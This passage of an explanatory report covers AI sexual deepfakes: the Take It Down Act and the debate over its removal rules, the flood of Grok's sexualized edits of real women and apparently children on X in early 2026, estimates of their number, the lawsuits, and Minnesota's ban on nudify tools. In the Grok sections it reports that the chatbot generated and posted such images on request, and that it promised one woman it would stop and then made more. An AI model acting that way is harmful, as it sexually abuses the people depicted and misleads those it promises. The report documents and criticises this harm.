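When the roundup came out, Megan's lawsuit against the blogger Milagro Cooper was on trial in Miami. Megan accused Cooper of defaming her and of directing followers to the deepfake. On December 1, 2025, the jury found Cooper liable and awarded $75,000, which fell to $59,000 because the defamation claim failed on a procedural rule. The case succeeded because a Florida law let Megan sue Cooper for promoting the video, even though Cooper had not made it, and because Megan could identify her and afford a trial.

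### What the Take It Down Act requires

The existing federal law gave victims no such right to sue. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the Take It Down Act in the Senate, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Its two main parts are a criminal offense for individuals and a removal requirement for platforms.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Agreeing to have an image made does not count as agreeing to its publication, a point that Together for Girls welcomed. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. If the person shown is a minor, intent to humiliate is enough, so calling it a prank is a weak defense. The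 maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

Two of the Act's limits matter for the images in Todd's coverage. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. It also covers a deepfake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. Weatherbed thought Grok's version of Swift was recognizable but slightly off, so someone who published it could argue that the Act doesn't apply. This second limit is a flaw in the law, since images that QTCinderella knew were fake still hurt her.

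The second part of the act covers notice and removal. A victim sends a platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Platforms had a year to prepare, and FOSI's *The Girls are Online* (2026) gives the deadline as May 19, 2026. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) explains that the duty applies to public sites and apps built around users' posts, with no minimum size. Internet providers and email are exempt.

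The Act does not ban nudify tools or make it a crime to create an image without publishing it. Puglielli and Craanen argued for intervening earlier, when people first look for the tools, through search results, blocking and possibly a ban on the apps. Their case is strong for schools, where a picture can reach everyone a girl knows before she requests its removal.

### The dispute over removal

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the aim of protecting victims but objected to the removal system. Anyone can send a notice, including someone who wants a lawful picture removed, and the Act sets no specific penalty for a false notice. A platform risks federal enforcement if it ignores a valid notice but has legal protection if it deletes lawful material in good faith, so deleting is the safe choice when it has only 48 hours to decide. Small sites without moderators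 have the strongest reason to delete without checking. Adult performers who publish their own work are obvious potential targets for false reports.

The critics also feared that the bill could be used for political ends. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use it for himself, because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. On a Lawfare podcast, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that, in the longer term, lawmakers would copy the bill's model for other kinds of content, where there is less agreement about what should be removed.

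Supporters replied that the law was narrow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, argued that the Act serves a compelling interest and that the images it covers have little or no expressive value. It also cited the existing First Amendment exceptions for obscenity and child sexual abuse material. This is a good defense of the criminal provision, because a court examines the image before anyone goes to prison, but it doesn't answer the objection to the removal requirement, since a narrow definition protects lawful images only if somebody checks them against it.

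A better reply is that the two mistakes aren't equally serious, because a site can restore a picture it wrongly deleted but can't recall a fake nude that thousands of people have saved. Even 48 hours may be too long, since the most-viewed post of the Swift images in 2024 was up for only about 17. Congress could keep the deadline and still answer much of the objection by penalizing knowingly false notices and letting people contest removals, as copyright law does.

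Todd's view of the Act in 2025 is unknown, as no statement of hers about it from that year has been found. The show notes from mid-June to November 21 never mention it, even for the four roundups about sexual images. She may have discussed it on air, or in the weeks around its signing in May.

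## 2026: Grok's mass undressing of women and the first enforcement

On December 29, 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, gained a photo-editing feature. A user could reply to a woman's picture with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok's account would post the altered version in the same thread. Grok had obeyed some such requests since at least May. But according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026), only premium subscribers could generate images at first, and X didn't open image generation to all users until that December.

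On X, a user could type one line of text and Grok would make the picture and publish it under the woman's own post, while someone using a nudify website has to save her photo, upload it, download the result and decide where to send it. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2 and found Grok's sexualized version the next day, according to court filings described by KQED. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, pointed out in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual Abuse* that nudify apps had existed for years, but this one was inside a social network.

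The trend seems to have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves as advertising, according to Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025). Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not agreed. On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

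### Todd's January 10 episode

On January 7, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. The same day, an X user asked Grok to put a bikini on an image of her body, slumped in her car. Grok did so, according to Mother Jones' *Grok Deepfaked Renée Nicole Good's Body Into a Bikini* (2026).

Three days later, There Are No Girls on the Internet released *Elon's Grok Sexualized Renee Good's Dead Body — And He's Laughing About It*. Its show notes accuse Musk of laughing off the abuse and of building AI for abusers, and they compare the American response with other countries' responses.

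The first accusation is well supported. Musk replied "perfect" when Grok put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and Webworm's *Grok Is A Massive Pervert* reports that he also posted a picture of a toaster in one. But these jokes were about the bikini trend. Nobody reported him laughing at the picture of Good, though the episode's title could leave listeners thinking he did.

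The claim that xAI built the tool for abusers is harder to prove, because it is about intent. According to Baldocchi in *Defective by Design?*, a Loyola Law School article, Musk had resisted guardrails on Grok inside the company. xAI had also sold a "spicy" video preset since the summer. But *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok typically refused to make fully nude images on X. That restriction would be odd in a product meant for abusers. It is easier to defend the narrower charge that xAI released a tool that people would obviously abuse and left it open to everyone for ten days.

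The episode relied on reporting by Kat Tenbarge, who writes the newsletter Spitfire News, and Samantha Cole of 404 Media. That week in Spitfire News (2026), Tenbarge reported contacting 24 major advertisers on X and nine investors in xAI and getting very little response from either group. Tenbarge also analyzed public posts and found that most of the victims were women and girls of color. Findings on race are rare in a field where victims are mostly counted by sex.

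In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called the events on X "an escalation of the way it's always been". Todd seems to have taken a similar position as a guest on the podcast Stuff Mom Never Told You. The description of her episode, *How Grok is Hurting Women and Children*, presents the images as part of a pattern across several platforms. This view is right about the motives, but it could lead people to underestimate how much distribution had changed. MrDeepFakes, the largest of the earlier deepfake sites, held 43,000 videos at its peak. At the rate the Times estimated, Grok posted that many sexualized pictures of women in a little over five hours, although a still image takes less work to make than a video.

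The comparison with other countries was fair when Todd made it. Britain, India, Malaysia and the European Commission opened investigations. Nolan (2026) explained in Fortune's *Why Ashley St. Clair ... is taking on his AI empire* that the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global revenue. Nolan also says Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned X, though Landers, Cuevas and Craig, reporting for PBS, describe countries banning the chatbot itself.

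In the United States, the states took most of the action. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and a week later the attorneys general of 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia sent the company a joint letter. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, and three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. At the time, the Defense Department had a $200 million contract with xAI.

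### How many images Grok made

The notes to Todd's episode give a rate of about one image a minute. The figure comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI images. On December 31 its staff briefly browsed the public photo tab of Grok's account and counted pictures of apparently real women that someone had sexualized with no clear sign of consent. They correctly described their estimate as conservative.

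The figure was probably too low even for the days before the surge. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1, and its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, four-fifths of them women. Not all of those were real women who had not consented, but Grok was then posting about 24 images a minute, so one abusive image a minute would be only about 4% of its output. The figure was also ten days old by the time the episode came out.

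Later researchers counted far more. Genevieve Oh, who had tracked the Bobbi Althoff video in 2024, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

The New York Times got a count of Grok's posts from an analytics company. Its reporters ran 525,000 of the images Grok had posted through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

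The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualized. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images from the period would be sexualized.

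| Source | Period | What it counted | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Part of December 31 | Sexualized images of apparently real women, with no sign of consent | About 1 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 112 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | About 139 |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women, men and children | About 190 |

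The two large estimates conflict less than they seem. CCDH's extra two days added only about 200,000 images, so they explain little of the gap. CCDH also counted men and children, and it treated any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexual. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the Times's 1.8 million.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain, because it is based on only 101 pictures in the sample. From sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A person or software also had to judge ages from appearance.

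None of the large estimates measures consent. CCDH did not say how many of the people in its images had agreed to them, as an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily pointed out, so its three million includes performers who were advertising themselves. These performers were probably a small minority, since AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that 83% of those requesting images appeared to be male. The estimates also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Todd's figure was almost certainly too low by a factor of dozens, and probably of more than a hundred.

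### What X and xAI did about it

X blamed its users. A spokesperson told Tenbarge in a statement that X would punish people who made illegal content with Grok just as it punished those who uploaded it. X's reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children did lead to some arrests, according to Mike Masnick of Techdirt, and in July xAI sued a Grok user over child abuse images.

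But the statement covered only illegal content, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is usually legal. X left up 15 sexualized or violent deepfakes that Tenbarge had sent it. Reporters who wrote to xAI got an automatic reply reading "Legacy media lies". Several news outlets nevertheless ran headlines saying that Grok had apologized. User Mag criticized the headlines because a chatbot had produced the apology and nobody at the company had made one.

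On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but it also meant that X was charging for the undressing of women. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones.

The restrictions worked fairly well on X itself. A follow-up test, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse: An Update on Grok Unleashed* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. That was on or before the day of the second announcement, so the paid limit or an unannounced filter probably caused much of the drop. The Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

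They did much less elsewhere. Grok's app and website still produced full nudity and sexual acts, more explicit than anything the researchers had seen it post on X. In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a politician among the public creations on Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. X had mostly ended the public humiliation of women in their own replies, but a man could still make a fake nude of a colleague.

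### The lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She says Grok turned pictures from her X profile into sexual images, including some that showed her as a child. One image showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas. According to her complaint, Grok promised to stop when she asked but then made many more images, and X cut off the income from her account.

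Section 230 would probably defeat an ordinary suit against a platform over its users' posts. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, drafted the complaint to avoid this. She argues that Grok's pictures are "xAI's own creation", as The Verge (2026) reported, and not users' posts. She also treats Grok as a defective product. Under New York law, St. Clair would have to show that the design was not reasonably safe and that it was a substantial factor in causing her injury. A jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its risks.

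xAI could answer that users chose the victim and asked for the picture. That is true, but a request to put someone in a bikini contains no picture of her in one. Grok made it, and Grok's account published it. St. Clair therefore has a better case for getting past Section 230 than someone whose fake nude was made elsewhere and uploaded to X by a stranger.

The January restrictions may help St. Clair too, because they suggest that a safer design was available earlier. Under federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but they can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies that.

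No ruling on these arguments has been reported, because the two sides have been disputing which court should hear the case. xAI moved St. Clair's suit to federal court and sued her in Texas, saying X's terms of service required her to sue there. She replied that her claim concerned images made of her, not her own use of X. In April she asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to the docket in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The latest known step came in August, when xAI asked the court to let its suit proceed, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported.

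A proposed class action in California has had more success. Its four plaintiffs include the woman from South Carolina, a man who had posted a shirtless photo, and a woman who says her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. xAI argued that the three who use X had accepted its terms by clicking a "Got it" button. In September the judge refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If the court certifies the class, people without St. Clair's fame or lawyer could benefit from the result.

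### Todd's spring episodes

Todd's podcast returned to the subject in its April 11 news roundup, whose title includes "Sex Pest Take-It-Down Conviction". The listing on Play Podcasts has no description, so it isn't clear whose conviction this was or whether the images were AI-made.

The next episode, *The Racist AI TikTok Scam That's Flooding Your Feed*, came out on April 14 and concerned sexualized AI-generated images of Black women who do not exist. Todd was probably referring to the same episode in May when she recalled a recent discussion of videos in which invented Black people tell hard-luck stories to sell mass-produced goods. Such images are not sexual deepfakes, since there is no real person whose consent is missing. They can still spread racist stereotypes and cheat the people who buy the goods. But nobody can ask for their removal under the Take It Down Act, which protects identifiable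 people. (If the maker has put an invented face on a real woman's body, as in the Instagram scheme Todd discussed in 2024, there is a real victim as well.)

In the May 8 roundup, Todd discussed a real woman, Ally Louks ("Ali Lux" in the machine-made transcript of Todd's words, StationLM's *Jeff Bezos Met Gala; Sarah Paulson Protest Look; OpenAI Stalking Lawsuit* (2026)). Louks earned a Cambridge doctorate with a dissertation on the politics of smell in literature, and her cheerful post about finishing it drew rape and death threats. Now an Instagram page with more than three million followers, posing as the actor Peter Dinklage, was using an AI-made likeness of her to advertise a fetish marketplace. In the advertisement, a "doctor of smell" with a useless degree pays off her debts by selling worn leggings to men.

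Louks wrote that Britain had laws against this, but "I still can't do anything to get these posts taken down". Some people told her to leave public life, which Todd said was "just so not a solution" because speaking to the public is part of Louks's work. Todd called the story "humiliation fan fiction" and thought its makers wanted to "sexually humiliate her because she is a woman". That may well be true of whoever wrote the story, but the advertisement also had a commercial purpose.

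Todd connected the case to a UN Women report, which she said found that 45% of female journalists surveyed censored themselves on social media. The figure supports her point that harassment silences women, although it doesn't show how much of the silence is due to AI. The Take It Down Act probably wouldn't have covered the advertisement even if Louks had lived in the United States, because the advertisement, as Todd described it, sexualized her through its story and did not show her naked.

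In the same episode, Todd discussed a woman who was suing OpenAI because her former partner had used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her. Todd complained that the woman had begged the company for help and it "basically did nothing". As with Grok, Todd held the tool's maker responsible as well as the man who used it.

Whether the podcast covered sexual deepfakes again between June and December 2026 is uncertain.

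### Enforcing removal, and banning the tools

According to Newsroom America, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by May 20, 2026, the day after the Take It Down Act's removal requirement took effect. In September the agency told victims how to complain about a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No fine against a platform was publicly known by then, and it is unclear whether the FTC has imposed one since.

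This process suits a victim who knows of one picture on one site. It would have achieved little against Grok in January. At the rate the Times estimated, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualized images of women in the 48 hours the process allows for removing the first one. Most of Grok's sexualized images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the Act generally doesn't cover such images.

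Minnesota took a different approach and banned the tools. Since August 1, companies whose apps or websites let users make nonconsensual sexualized images have faced fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, and the Trump administration's Justice Department supported the suit. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the state was responding to "the unique harms stemming from the new technology", as quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026).

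Masnick, who thinks people should shun nudify apps and Grok alike, still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad", meaning that it would also restrict a lot of lawful expression. Frank's refusal of a preliminary injunction leaves that question open, because it is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. But unlike the Take It Down Act, the ban can work before anyone publishes a picture, because it applies to the company that offers to make one.
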